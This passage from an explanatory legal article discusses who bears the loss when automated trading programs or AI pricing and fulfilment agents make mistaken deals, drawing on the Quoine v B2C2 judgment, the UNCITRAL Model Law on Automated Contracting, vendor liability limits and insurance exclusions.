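Four judges rejected that argument. First, they held that the traders hadn't made a mistake about a term of the contract. Both programs had set and accepted prices as designed, and the traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

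Second, the majority found that B2C2 did not know of a mistake and had no reason to know of one. Its program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing it and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he thought such trades were unlikely. The majority added that the parties had chosen to trade without a final review, and saw no reason for a court to add one.

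Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to cancel. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance argued that if judges consider only what a programmer foresaw, they ignore the market conditions that would have alerted a person. He noted that the same problem could arise through no fault of the exchange, for instance if a hacker cut the connection. His approach would also have let a court protect anyone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

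The dissent gives a fairer result for a price that was 250 times too high, because both sides recognised the error immediately and could easily have reversed it. The certainty of the majority's approach matters more for smaller errors, where traders could otherwise dispute any deal they regretted.

The majority's test could help the retailer against a bot written specifically to exploit mistakes, such as one that looks for misplaced decimal points and buys before the seller notices. The owner of an ordinary bargain-hunting bot would have a stronger claim to the goods.

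But the majority's first point could hurt the retailer in a dispute with its suppliers. The fulfilment agent ordered 83,200 units deliberately, on the mistaken assumption that the demand was real. The judges relied on an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, in which one company noticed that the other had based a settlement on the wrong date and said nothing. The settlement was still binding. The retailer might therefore be released from many of its customers' orders and still owe its suppliers $3.3 million.

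### A model law for unexpected actions

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to use in their own legislation. It covers both deterministic programs and systems that can respond differently to the same input. The accompanying guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output, even when that output is unexpected (UNCITRAL, 2025).

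Article 8 provides an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on an automated action if both of these conditions are true:

- The party responsible for the action couldn't reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

The guide applies this to programming errors and outside interference, so it could cover both faulty and compromised agents. It is also more generous to sellers than the *Digilandmall* rules, because it doesn't require improper conduct by a buyer who should have recognised the mistake. But the first condition could be a problem for a careless retailer. If its pricing agent had misplaced decimal points before, a customer could argue that the retailer should have expected it to happen again.

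The model law doesn't resolve the disagreement in *Quoine*. Its drafters considered a rule for deciding what a party knows when a program acts for it, but left the question to judges.

The model law applies only in countries that enact it, and they can leave out Article 8. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL model laws. A retailer that sells abroad would need to check each country's legislation, including whether it contains Article 8.

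### Who pays?

Suppose customers keep the 6,000 delivered units, which costs the retailer $234,000, and suppliers charge $333,000 for late cancellations. The retailer bears the whole $567,000 unless a contract, an insurance policy or a court makes someone else pay.

The retailer could try to recover its loss from the vendor that supplied the pricing agent, but software contracts commonly limit a vendor's liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the agent costs $2,000 a month, the limit would be $24,000, or about 4% of the loss. The vendor could also argue that the retailer should have set a minimum price. UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims against vendors to other laws.

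A marketplace's terms determine whether it will cancel orders, refund its fees or compensate sellers. In the penny sale of 2014, Amazon wouldn't reimburse sellers for orders it had already shipped. A supplier may bear some of the loss if its contract lets the buyer cancel for free after the supplier has bought materials.

Insurance may not cover much of the loss either. General liability policies mainly pay for harm to other people, whereas this loss is the retailer's own. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, that excludes claims arising from generative AI. A crime or cyber policy might pay if a thief used a stolen key to change prices, but it might not pay for a misplaced decimal point, which involves no theft or break-in. The retailer could therefore have cover for a compromised agent but not a faulty one, and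 might struggle to prove which it had.

The Singapore judgments also leave open how courts should treat AI agents. The majority in *Quoine* could look to the programmer because B2C2's program did only what he had written, but nobody at the retailer or its vendor chose the $6 price. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

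Before buying at $6, a shopper's AI agent might log that the price looks like a mistake. In *Digilandmall*, a similar message helped show what a buyer knew. If no person wrote or read the log entry, a court would have to decide whether it shows that the shopper knew of the mistake.
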